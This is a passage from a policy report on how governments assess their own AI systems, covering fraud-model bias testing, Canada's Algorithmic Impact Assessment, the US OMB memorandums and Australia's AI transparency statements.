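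So a court helps most when it asks for evidence that an authority can't produce just by writing a document. This is easier with software than with a railway, because someone can run the software on known cases and count the errors. But courts act only when someone sues, and most people whom a fraud model flags will never learn that a model was involved. Bridges, by contrast, knew about the cameras and had a campaign group's lawyers. By 2008, five years into the American duty to assess privacy, nobody had gone to court over one of those assessments.

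### Which levers change decisions

The table gives a rough judgement of how each lever affects completion and decisions.

| Lever | Completion | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Training, guidance and networks | Small effect, mostly in departments that already cared | Few changes |
| A legal duty without enforcement | Large effect, but departments still miss important cases | Few changes, mostly small |
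| Targets and public rankings | Large effect | Fast improvement if the aim itself is easy to count |
| A reviewer that can delay a proposal | Large effect for proposals within its remit | Some changes, on the subjects the reviewer checks |
| An expert inside the agency with independent standing | Depends on the expert's remit and staff | Early and sometimes substantial changes, until the expert loses support |
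| Courts | Large effect, with longer documents | Occasional large changes, often years late |

The first two levers mainly lead departments to complete more assessments. The others can change decisions, but each depends on a condition that many governments would find inconvenient. The rows on rankings and embedded experts are less certain than the rest, because the evidence for rankings comes from staffing and the evidence for embedded experts comes mostly from one office.

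The most promising combination of measures for the welfare ministry would begin with a legal duty to publish the fraud model's error rates for each group. The ministry's own statistician would need the right to report directly to parliament. An outside reviewer would need the power to stop the purchase and a remit that explicitly covers equality and children's rights as well as costs. Claimants would need notice that a model had flagged them, without which they could hardly take the ministry to court. The reviewer should also decide whether the ministry can skip the assessment, because the ministry might otherwise avoid review by calling the fraud model an urgent or minor update.

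## How AI systems differ from laws and policies as things to assess

Most of the evidence on impact assessments comes from bills, budgets and spending programmes. Officials who assess an AI system will work under the same deadlines and ministers as officials who assess a bill, so this evidence is probably a good guide to how hard they will try. It is a weaker guide to what they can find out about the system. They can test the software on old cases before anyone relies on it, which is impossible with most laws, but they may not know how it works or be able to stop it from changing.

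### Child rights assessments of digital products

Children's advocates have extended child rights impact assessments from laws to software. In General Comment No. 25 (2021), on the digital environment, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child called on states to mandate these assessments so that governments consider children's rights when regulating digital products and companies do so when designing them. Mukherjee, Pothong and Livingstone, in *Child Rights Impact Assessment* (2021), a report for the Digital Futures Commission research project, judged the assessments "highly valuable but underused". They point out that children often use services that companies designed for adults. Software companies, like transport ministries, may therefore give little thought to children.

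Companies now have instructions for assessing how their technology affects children's rights. UNICEF's *Assessing child rights impacts in relation to the digital environment* is a 2025 toolbox for any company that develops, deploys or uses digital technology, including AI. Its main part is a spreadsheet that assessors fill in, which produces some of the results automatically. UNICEF also publishes guidance on AI and children, with recommendations for both policies and systems.

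Companies have been slower to use such tools. Livingstone and Pothong (2025) interviewed product designers and developers, reviewed technology businesses' practices, and found only partial use of child rights assessments. The best practice mostly followed data protection law, or came from telecoms companies that UNICEF and others had lobbied. This supports the view that enforceable rules change behaviour, though persuasion evidently had some effect too. Companies may also do more of this work than the number of assessments suggests. According to BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, companies consider children in broader human rights reviews, product reviews and safety work.

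### Officials can test a system before they use it

Suppose the welfare ministry fills in a questionnaire about its fraud model. It truthfully answers that the model does not use claimants' country of birth, that an official checks every case the model flags, and that the model flags honest claimants about 4 per cent of the time. A reviewer would probably approve the model.

The ministry then runs the model on 10,000 past claims that it knows were honest, and splits the results by where the claimant was born. (These figures are invented.)

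| Claimants | Honest claims | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 8,000 | 240 | 3% |
| Born abroad | 2,000 | 160 | 8% |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

The model wrongly flags people born abroad more than two and a half times as often as people born in the country. The average does not show this difference because most claimants were born in the country. The officials did not know about it, so they could not have reported it in the questionnaire.

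Economists can do something similar for a few laws, such as a benefit cap, by applying the new rules to survey data on households. For most laws, officials can only predict the effects. An AI system is therefore easier to assess than a typical bill, provided that someone tests it. Rotterdam told journalists that it had never run code to check whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias.

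Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tested a model meant to pick out welfare applications for investigation with less bias than its caseworkers. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the first version flagged 43.88 per cent of those without Dutch citizenship and 25.86 per cent of Dutch citizens.

The same model looked unfair to Dutch applicants on a different measure. Of the Dutch applicants it flagged, 39.60 per cent had done nothing wrong, compared with 33.33 per cent of the others. If two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. A city can't determine from a test which measure to use. Amsterdam chose a third one, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread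 the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city then adjusted the training data until most of the bias against migrants was gone. But the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and after the adjustment that gap widened. A team concerned only with nationality could easily miss this, though a children's ombudsperson would want to know.

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam tried the adjusted model on real applications. The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations but was not much better at finding applications that deserved one. The city shelved it in November. Few child rights or gender assessments have had such a clear effect on a decision, but Amsterdam had wanted a fair model from the start, and a less willing city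 might have stopped testing after the first encouraging result.

Whoever runs a test can also make the results look better. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics. Yorke tried eight reasonable set-ups with different instructions and examples, and compared the answers with labels from human coders. One set-up matched the human labels 69.6 per cent of the time. When Yorke left out the questions on which the set-ups disagreed, that set-up's score rose to 79.0 per cent, although the model's answers had not changed.

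Yorke also tried a rule that sends doubtful answers to a human reviewer. With the same threshold, the rule flagged 0.9 per cent of answers in one set-up and 41.0 per cent in another, partly because of a quirk in how Yorke extracted the confidence scores. But an official could truthfully write "a person reviews uncertain cases" about either set-up.

Tests are most reliable where experts can check the truth directly. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, which ophthalmologists can also examine. Amsterdam had no such standard, and admitted that its staff's judgements about which applications deserved investigation were open to interpretation. Mukundan and colleagues also point out that an accurate score doesn't show that acting on it will improve anything. That depends on how officials and claimants respond, and the welfare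 ministry would still have to predict those responses, much as it would for a bill.

### The system changes after approval

A law's text stays the same until someone amends it, usually in public, but a supplier can update an AI model overnight. Officials can also start using the model for a purpose its assessors never considered. For example, a ministry might buy a tool to sort letters by subject and later use it to decide which to answer first.

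Even an unchanged set-up can give different answers. When Yorke ran one of the eight set-ups five times with the same settings, 65 of the 1,200 questions got a different label at least once. These runs took place about five months after the main experiment. Yorke had used the model's general name rather than a dated version, so some of the differences between set-ups may have come from changes to the model in the meantime. A ministry that writes only a product's name on its assessment will have the same trouble working out which version it approved.

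A single assessment therefore goes out of date faster for AI than for a law. In its draft guidance on AI, which Mukherjee and colleagues cite, UNICEF asked for continuous assessment of effects on children throughout a system's development. This would be demanding for governments that have rarely gone back to check the effects of even one law.

But repeating an assessment is also much easier with software. Once the welfare ministry has a set of past claims with known answers, it can run every new version on them and compare the error rates. It would need to refresh the claims periodically, because claimants change too. Yorke suggests a short record that names the version tested, its intended use, any cases left out of the test, and the results that should lead to further action. A government could add a rule that suspends approval when the supplier changes the version, until the ministry has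 repeated the test.

### The supplier has the facts and the agency signs the form

An AI tool that a ministry buys can be harder to assess than a bill it drafts. The ministry can read every clause of the bill, but it may have to sign a statement about the tool's training data without ever having seen that data. South Wales Police had this problem in the Bridges case, when the manufacturer would not release details of its training data.

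Yorke compared 37 British and EU documents on checking AI in public services. The British documents mostly tell public bodies to check their own use of AI, but the template for public records of AI tools lets these bodies leave the model's specification blank for some off-the-shelf products. The EU's AI Act puts more of the work on suppliers, who must state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions. Many suppliers also assess their own systems' compliance with the Act, and they have considerable choice over what to measure. A ministry might therefore have the supplier's accuracy figure and still need to test the system on its own claimants.

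Outsiders can assess some products without relying on the supplier's account. The Dutch interior ministry paid a consultancy, Berenschot, to assess how Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok affect children's rights, and sent the results to parliament in September 2025. Berenschot checked its findings with a panel of children and a survey of parents, and let the companies comment on the drafts. The ministry's covering letter, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), describes the method as voluntary and a way to start a conversation. Parents and children can describe what an app does to them, but they presumably know little about how the company decides which videos to show.

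An agency that builds its own system avoids much of this problem. Amsterdam used a type of model whose workings people can inspect, with only 15 pieces of information about each application. The city listed the model in a public register of algorithms and noted there that staff had analysed its bias.

When journalists asked to test the model, privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving them individual records, so the city ran their tests itself and returned only the totals. An equality body could make a similar arrangement with a supplier that won't release its data, but it would have to trust the supplier to report the totals honestly. Even an honest supplier might be unable to reproduce its earlier results exactly, as happened with some of Amsterdam's.

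### One model can serve many agencies

Each ministry writes its own laws, but several may buy access to the same general-purpose model. If each has to assess it, they will all ask the supplier the same questions about training data and security. A central body could answer those questions once, making this part of the work easier than assessing separate laws. Each ministry would still need to test the model on its own tasks, since a model that summarises letters well may be bad at judging claims.

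The combined effect of several agencies' AI systems is harder to see. Suppose that the benefits, housing and tax offices each use AI to read letters from the public, and each misreads letters from 2 per cent of people. If the offices use unrelated models whose mistakes fall on different people at random, all three will misread letters from about eight people in a million. If they share one model that always misreads the same people, perhaps because of how they write, all three will misread letters from 20,000 people in a million. Each office would report a 2 per cent error rate in both cases.

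Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, but Yorke's experiment shows that shared mistakes are a realistic worry. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups chose the same label, and it differed from the human coders' label. The human coders may have been wrong on some of these. Still, three offices that get the same answer from the same model haven't confirmed it independently.

Requiring each agency to assess its own system does little about this, even if all the assessments are good. Someone also has to know which agencies use which model and compare their results for the same groups of people. A central register of models would be a sensible start.

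### Assessors may disagree about the same system

Assessors often have to decide how risky a system is before they know which duties apply to it. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched 11 employees of a large industrial company classify their own systems under the AI Act, using an online tool with definitions and examples. Some could not tell whether their system counted as AI under the Act, and many struggled with the term "safety component". Several misread questions about banned practices because they thought about how someone might misuse the system rather than what it was for. Only half said they felt confident using the tool alone. In a second group, 21 of 67 people had difficulty with particular questions. The study did not measure how often two people would classify the same system differently, but such confusion makes disagreement likely. The confusion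 may be worse in a ministry that has bought its system and knows less about it.

Other researchers have measured agreement on related tasks, and the results vary a great deal:

- In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers scored how well reports on AI models covered various social effects. Pairs of volunteers gave exactly the same score 85 per cent of the time.
- In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated security safeguards from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60 per cent of the ratings and were within one point on 97 per cent.
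- In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), groups of three people judged whether lists of risks and remedies for various uses of AI were correct. Their agreement was only 25 per cent for the risks and 23 per cent for the remedies, on a measure where 100 per cent is perfect.
- In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI's responses on mental health. Only about 27 per cent of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses.

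The studies use different statistics, so their figures are not directly comparable. But people seem to agree fairly well about what a document contains and much less about whether a harm is serious or a response is safe. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) reports a similar pattern among four people who sorted 87 requirements of the AI Act. They agreed most about duties to produce documents and least about which requirements concerned risks specific to AI.

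Some of this disagreement is avoidable. The security assessors mostly disagreed when they had only a written description of a safeguard and nothing to inspect, and in doubtful cases the lower score stood. A reviewer of the welfare ministry's model could also use the lower score when in doubt, which would give the ministry a reason to provide test results instead of assurances.

The mental health experts' disagreement is harder to remove. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes responses, because they had different views of what an AI should do for a person in distress. Averaging their scores would hide a serious dispute, so publishing each opinion separately, as in the shared-file design, would be better.

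None of these studies compares AI systems with laws, and officials surely disagree about bills too. But they can settle part of a disagreement about an AI system by testing it.

### AI can write the assessment

A ministry can now use one AI model to draft the assessment of another. Teams already use AI to suggest risks or fill in parts of these documents, according to *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026). The European Commission uses a commercial planning tool that includes an AI risk generator.

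*PIA-Bench* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2026) tested how good such drafts are. It gave five AI models descriptions of the systems covered by 73 published US federal privacy assessments, then compared the models' lists of risks with the agencies' own. The best model found about 42 per cent of the agencies' risks. Its overall score, which also penalised suggestions that matched nothing on the agency's list, was 0.40 out of 1 for risks and 0.42 for remedies. For comparison, a randomly chosen assessment of a different system scored about 0.19.

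The models missed 30.5 per cent of the risks about security breaches and unauthorised access, but 91.2 per cent of those about people being unable to see, correct or challenge the information an agency holds on them. The latter risks matter most to a parent whose benefit stops without explanation. A ministry that relied on such a draft would learn about most of the security risks but almost nothing about appeals.

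All five models were small or mid-sized, so stronger models would probably do better. The agencies' assessments were also used as the right answers, although some American privacy assessments have been very poor. A model lost points if it identified a real risk that the agency had overlooked.

Govers and colleagues instead studied AI as an assistant. In ten workshops, 54 people discussed either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating donated kidneys, some with AI help and some without. Teams that used AI on the chatbot listed 48 per cent more benefits, risks and remedies, and outside raters found these more plausible and more useful. AI helped much less on the kidney system, where the gains were mainly in unusual risks and effective remedies. The risks people came up with on their own tended to be societal and long-term, while the AI mostly suggested ways the model could fail.

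Using AI may also make assessors less wary. One participant said that team members under time pressure became "less critical of what the tool said". After the chatbot workshops, people who had used AI felt less anxious about the chatbot and more willing to recommend it. That may have been reasonable, since they had also found more remedies, but a ministry seeking approval for its fraud model would welcome the effect even if it were unjustified.

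Using AI to draft assessments weakens the argument that the work they require pushes agencies to hire specialists or redesign their projects. A ministry that can produce a plausible 40-page assessment in an afternoon has little reason to do either. The equality body or the ombudsperson might gain more from the same software, since they have few staff and could use it to look for gaps in the ministry's draft. They would still have to ask the ministry for the system's error rates, because an AI model can't work those out from a description of the system.

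## AI assessments that governments require of their own agencies

Canada has the longest record of making government departments assess their own AI. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Before using such a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA).

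The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in a decision about someone's rights or benefits, whether or not the technology counts as AI. The welfare ministry's fraud model would therefore be covered whatever the ministry called it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists estimating the probability of fraud as an example of what the directive covers.

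### How the Canadian questionnaire works

The AIA is an online form with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Most answers earn points. A system can score up to 169 risk points: 55 for its data, 52 for its effects on people and the environment, and 62 for the project, software, algorithm and type of decision combined.

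The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, for steps such as consulting people, testing data for bias and letting people appeal. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of these points can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels: Level I up to 25 per cent, Level II up to 50, Level III up to 75 and Level IV above that.

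A system with 95 risk points scores 56 per cent, which is Level III. If the department also claims 62 mitigation points, the deduction lowers the score to 48 per cent and the system moves to Level II, where an official no longer has to make the final decision. The department answers both sets of questions itself. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that scores like these can create risks of their own when people make errors or misread them.

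The instructions also tell a department that doesn't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for the mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. On the risk questions, however, a department that has never checked for a problem gets the same score as one that checked and found nothing.

The level determines the department's other duties. This table follows the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

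| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| GBA Plus, the gender and diversity analysis | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Telling people about the system | None | Notice | Notice and published details | Notice and published details |
| Explaining a refusal to the person | General explanation online | Individual explanation | Individual explanation | Individual explanation |
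| Final decision by a human | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Approval before launch | None | None | The department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At every level, departments must test their data and models for bias before launch, monitor the results, consult their lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision.

### A worked example from employment insurance

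Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs employment insurance, has to recalculate a claim when new information arrives. This happens about 300,000 times a year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a model on its past data to predict whether recalculating an old, inactive claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department could then close the claims with no predicted change and let officers concentrate on the rest.

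Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists every answer and the points it received. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, but the method was the same.

| Area | Answers that earned points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Service would be slow or inefficient without the system | 2 |
| Algorithm | None; the department answered that it was neither secret nor hard to explain | 0 |
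| Decision | It concerns social assistance | 1 |
| Effects | Partial automation (2); effects reversible (1) and brief (1); "little to no impact" on rights, equality, health, finances and the environment (5) | 9 |
| Data | Personal information (4); several sources (4); links to other IT systems (4); decisions about the same people (2); four smaller items (4) | 18 |
| **Total** | | **30** |

The department earned 29 mitigation points, too few for the deduction, so the final score stayed at 30, which made the system Level I. On today's scale, 30 points would be about 18 per cent, also Level I.

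More than half of the score came from the data and less than a third from the effects. The department also gave little support for its claim that the effects were slight. It used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to answer six questions, including why the model would have little impact on rights and on equality. It answered "no" when asked whether the clients were particularly vulnerable, though many of them had lost their jobs.

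Two of the answers seem to contradict each other. The department recorded four risk points because the system interfaces with other IT systems, then claimed a mitigation point because the information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other. An outside reviewer would probably have noticed, but Level I systems don't require outside review.

The department says the model identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%", which is the most useful figure in the document, but doesn't explain what this is a percentage of. If it means that 90 per cent of the claims the model labels "no change" really have none, then closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. Some would have been overpaid, but the department acknowledges that the worst case is someone who was owed more.

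Officers check some closed claims at random, and they recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. But Level I did not require the department to tell people about the model, so a claimant might have no reason to ask. The department consulted its own lawyers, privacy office and policy staff, but nobody outside the federal government. It also answered that it had not done a GBA Plus of the data.

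The model may still be a good idea, since it could help officers more quickly reach people who are owed money. The document gives no error rates for any group, so an outsider can't tell whether the model's mistakes fall more heavily on women, immigrants or parents.

### How many assessments Canadian departments have published

In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat found that departments had published only five algorithmic impact assessments since the directive took effect. They noted that older systems were exempt and that the pandemic had diverted staff, and they thought many institutions might not know about the directive. The government's compliance rules allow financial penalties for individuals in severe cases, but the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone over the directive.

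By April 2024, five years after the directive took effect, the total had reached 18 (Western University, 2024). A research centre at the same university keeps a register of 303 automated tools, of which only 4 per cent, or about 12, had a publicly available government assessment. Some of the 303 would not have needed an AIA, so the 4 per cent figure is not a compliance rate.

The government published its own list on 28 November 2025 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems on it and noted the "limited presence" of completed AIAs. This comparison also needs care, because about 44 per cent of the systems were still in development and 86 per cent were tools for government employees. Many of those tools search documents or draft text,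 and they need no AIA unless they help to decide somebody's case.

That still leaves about 160 systems in production, and some clearly affect people. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. Its register entry barely describes how officers review the matches.

The register would be more useful if each entry showed whether the system needs an AIA, with a link to the AIA or the reason for an exemption. Law professor Teresa Scassa recommended such links in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, when the government was designing the register. Officials assembled the published register, an early version, from existing AIAs, information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other records. The Government of Canada (2025) acknowledges that some entries are incomplete.

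It is also hard to tell how many assessments came late. Bitar and colleagues found that the directive did not clearly state when a department had to release its AIA, so departments relied on ad hoc advice. ArriveCAN, the app that Canada required travellers to use during the pandemic, may be an example of a late assessment. Travellers began uploading proof of vaccination in July 2021. According to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, the AIA for the software that recognised those documents came out on 27 October. If the software was in use from the start, its assessment came out almost four months later. The government has since explicitly required departments to publish AIAs before launch.

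### Systems that the directive does not reach

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its founding law, although its tax decisions affect almost everyone. The agency has an AI system on the register that looks for fraudulent transactions. National security systems are also exempt, though the government encourages departments to apply as much of the directive as they safely can. A department can ask a central technology board for an exception from particular requirements.

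The exemption for systems from before April 2020 may be the most important, because governments keep software for a long time. A system loses it only when the department significantly changes what the system does or whom it affects. Since 2018 the immigration department has used Chinook, a tool that condenses visa applications so that officers can process them faster. Immigration lawyers complained that refusals became generic and seemed unconnected to the applicants' evidence.

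The department replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. That would not be enough to exempt a new tool, because summarising a client's information for an officer counts as automation under the government's own guide. Chinook's age is a stronger argument for exempting it. Chinook, the tool that worried lawyers most, is also not named on the register, the government's main list of such systems.

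### What successive reviews changed

The Secretariat originally had to review the directive every six months, but in its third review it recommended doing so every two years. The resulting 2023 amendments fixed several of the weaknesses it had found. Departments must now test the model as well as the data for bias, and publish a peer review, or a plain summary of it, before launch. The government also extended the directive to decisions about its own employees, after journalists and others raised concerns about AI in federal hiring.

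The fourth review, in 2024, proposed stricter duties. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would require departments to notify people about systems at every level, record complaints, and record each time an official overrules a system. A senior official would have to approve even a Level I system. Before launch, the department would send the Secretariat a summary of how the system was fair and met the requirements, and the Secretariat would publish an annual overview.

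These changes are useful, particularly the summary, because the Secretariat can't follow up on a missing AIA if it doesn't know the system exists. Current guidance refers to two reporting requirements where the 2023 text had one, so the government seems to have adopted at least part of the proposal. But the draft also deleted the directive's section on the consequences of non-compliance. The government's general compliance rules would presumably still apply, though as of the third review nobody had used them against a department for breaching the directive.

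### Who checks the answers

A department mostly consults its own staff about an AIA. It must involve its lawyers from the start and have its privacy office review the AIA before publication, and its diversity specialists should help with the questions on bias. The Secretariat maintains the form, answers questions and oversees compliance.

Linking AIAs to GBA Plus could be valuable because the analysis has to cover how the system, its data and its decisions affect different groups. But GBA Plus analyses have often been late or lacked enough data, and the Secretariat that oversees AIAs has accepted weak gender analyses.

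Expert review is the AIA's most promising source of outside knowledge. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) recommends allowing one to three months for the review and choosing reviewers with both technical and ethical expertise. The reviewer first checks the AIA's answers. If they look wrong, the reviewer should stop until the department resolves the problem, because a wrong answer could put the system at the wrong impact level. The reviewer then examines the data, bias tests, model and monitoring plans.

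However, the department chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work, which the guide lists as a possible conflict of interest. Reviewers don't have to rerun the department's tests. The department can publish a summary instead of the full review, and the guide says only that it should consider publishing its response. It can also reject the advice if it tells the reviewer why.

The immigration department uses a system that ranks visitor visa applications from abroad by risk, which affects how officers handle them. The National Research Council, a separate federal body, reviewed the system, and the government published both the review and the AIA. The case shows that one agency can supply knowledge about another's system, but the council advises on science and does not enforce equality or privacy law.

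Under the government's privacy policy, a department must also consider when to notify the Privacy Commissioner of a system that affects privacy. The AIA's instructions don't require the department to send the Commissioner the AIA itself. They don't mention a human rights commission or a children's advocate either, and the published outline of the form's risk areas doesn't mention children.

### Whether the Canadian assessments changed anything

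Evidence that an AIA led a department to change or abandon a system is hard to find, partly because of what departments have to publish. They are supposed to complete the form at the start of design and again just before launch, but they have to publish only the second version. If a department removed a biased input after the first AIA, nobody outside the department would know. Publishing both versions would take almost no extra work and would show what the department had changed.

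Outsiders have used the published AIAs mainly for research. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official documents on the visa system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The documents emphasised transparency, safeguards and limited effects. Applicants still couldn't tell how officials had reached their decisions, so they compared cases and guessed at the rules. They also described harm from long waits and uncertainty, which the researchers thought the AIA did not capture properly.

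The study suggests that a published AIA gives little help to someone with a refusal letter. An applicant wants to know why an officer rejected their file, but the AIA describes the system in general. Lawyers would need the system's error rates and the record of the individual case to make much use of the AIA in an appeal. However, people who discuss their visas on Reddit are probably more worried than the average applicant, and the study did not test whether the triage system caused the delays.

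### The United States replaced its rules before agencies had met them

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, told federal agencies to assess any AI that affected people's rights or safety. Under its memorandum M-24-10, agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI. They had to document each system's purpose, risks and data quality, test it in realistic conditions, and have it evaluated by someone who had not developed it. If a system affected rights, the agency also had to look for unfair differences between groups and consult the people affected.

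OMB needed agencies to know what AI they had, but many did not. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that only five of 20 agencies' AI inventories were complete. The inventories then improved, and the combined list for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries. Agencies classified a few hundred of these systems as affecting rights or safety, but obtained extensions of up to a year for about 200 of them.

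The new administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, before the extensions had run out. M-25-21 combines the two categories into "high-impact AI", defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must still do an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and benefits, its data, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. They must also test the system, monitor it, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal. The new memorandum dropped the detailed instructions on discrimination between groups and gave agencies another year, until April 2026, to comply.

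An agency with an extension could therefore use a high-impact system for two years after the first memorandum without finishing an assessment or breaking a deadline. Some delay was reasonable, because agencies can't easily test hundreds of existing systems at once and some of those systems do essential work. But until an assessment was finished, the people affected by the system had none of the protection it was supposed to give them.

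Under both memorandums, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system by determining in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The agency reports the waiver to OMB and publishes a summary. This process is more open than a one-line statement that no assessment is necessary, but the officer works for the agency that wants the system.

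The agency does not have to publish the assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an agency official accepts the remaining risk. Outsiders can learn from the inventory that a system exists and whether the agency regards it as high-impact, but not whether the assessment was any good. American agencies must publish many of their privacy assessments, so an outsider may learn more about how a system stores data than about how often it makes mistakes.

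### Australia's statements and its newer assessment duty

Australia began with a lighter requirement. Since a policy introduced in August 2024, most federal agencies have had to publish a short statement about how they use AI. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, searched the websites of 173 agencies for these statements in November 2025. They found 101, so 72 agencies, or 42 per cent, appeared to have none. They counted only documents with a recognisable title, so they may have missed a few published under other names.

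The typical statement was about 500 words and required a college-level reading ability, despite a rule that agencies use plain language. All 101 statements discussed compliance with regulations, 92 per cent described some kind of monitoring, 74 per cent covered how AI affects the public, and only 41 per cent defined AI.

The definition matters because agencies need not report systems that follow fixed rules. The tax office, for example, says it does not consider "rules-based analytics" to be AI. Pan and colleagues point out that an agency can derive rules from data with a statistical model and then fix them. The resulting system could have the same biases as the original model but stay off the list. Australia's automated Robodebt scheme used basic arithmetic to average people's annual income, and demanded repayment of welfare debts that many of them did not owe. A similar scheme might not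 count as AI under this definition.

Canada's broader definition would cover many rules-based systems, though it exempts plain calculations. Canadian officials would have to decide whether averaging someone's income was only a calculation or had replaced an officer's judgement about the evidence.

Agencies that deal with vulnerable people gave the firmest assurances. Services Australia, which pays most benefits, states that it does not use AI to process claims and that people make the final decisions. But such agencies generally don't explain how staff review the software's output or how often staff overrule it. The statement that people make the final decisions would be accurate whether the officer checking a fraud model's results investigated each case properly or approved a hundred in an hour.

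Pan and colleagues also found that small agencies often rely on a larger department's technology. The parliamentary departments, for instance, get theirs from the Department of Parliamentary Services. To learn how such an agency uses AI, a reader has to combine its statement with the larger department's. This arrangement gives small agencies expertise they could not afford on their own, but each agency may leave out of its statement something it assumes the other has covered.

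In December 2025 the government revised the policy to require agencies to assess the impact of riskier uses of AI. Each agency does its own assessment, has a senior official or internal board oversee any high-risk use, and reports that use to the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy. The requirement is too new to have much of a record, but the missing statements are a bad sign for compliance, because a 500-word description is far easier to produce than an assessment.

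### Who can say no

The three governments all leave most of the power with the agency that wants the system.

| | Who outside the agency sees the assessment | Who can refuse approval | Do other regulators receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The public; an expert chosen by the department at Levels II to IV; the Secretariat, if the department asks for help or it checks compliance | The department's top official at Level III; the Treasury Board at Level IV | Not automatically, though the Privacy Commissioner may hear about the system |
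| United States | Nobody by default; OMB receives waivers | The agency's own officials | Not automatically |
| Australia | Nobody by default; the Digital Transformation Agency hears about high-risk uses | A senior official or board inside the agency | Not automatically |

The Treasury Board is the only outside body in the table that can refuse to let an agency launch a system, and only at the highest level. If the welfare ministry's fraud model were rated Level II under the Canadian rules, the ministry would have to publish the AIA, do a GBA Plus and have one expert review the model. It could then launch the model without outside permission, and neither the equality body nor the children's ombudsperson would have received anything.

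### What each view got right

Canada has published few assessments so far, and many Australian agencies have not produced even a short statement. Advocates and sceptics both expected a mandate to result in many assessments, though sceptics thought most would be empty. The conditional view was more accurate, since it predicted that completion would be patchy where nobody checks.

GBA Plus, the Canadian government's gender analysis, is a good comparison because it operates in the same government as the AIA. Nearly every proposal to cabinet now includes one, and the central agencies would notice if it were missing. But a department can start using a Level I or II system without asking anyone outside the department, so a missing AIA doesn't delay the system. This probably explains more of the difference in how often the two assessments are completed than the content of either form does, although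 exemptions for older systems also reduce the number of AIAs.

The sceptics were right to worry about departments judging their own proposals. The employment insurance AIA repeats a paragraph and gives contradictory answers, which is close to what they predicted. But it is only one example, from the level with the fewest checks, so it can't represent the rest. Sceptics also have the stronger case for now on whether assessments change decisions, though Canada publishes only the final version of each assessment, which would hide many of the changes that advocates hope for.

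Advocates can point to the research council's review of the visa system, in which one public body examined another's software before the public saw the result. That review brought in more outside expertise than most child rights or gender assessments received. But the directive does not let such a reviewer stop a launch, and the conditional view implies that the advice will matter most when somebody can. Only Level IV systems would test this properly, by showing whether ministers on the Treasury Board ever refuse a system that a colleague wants.

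## The European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment for AI

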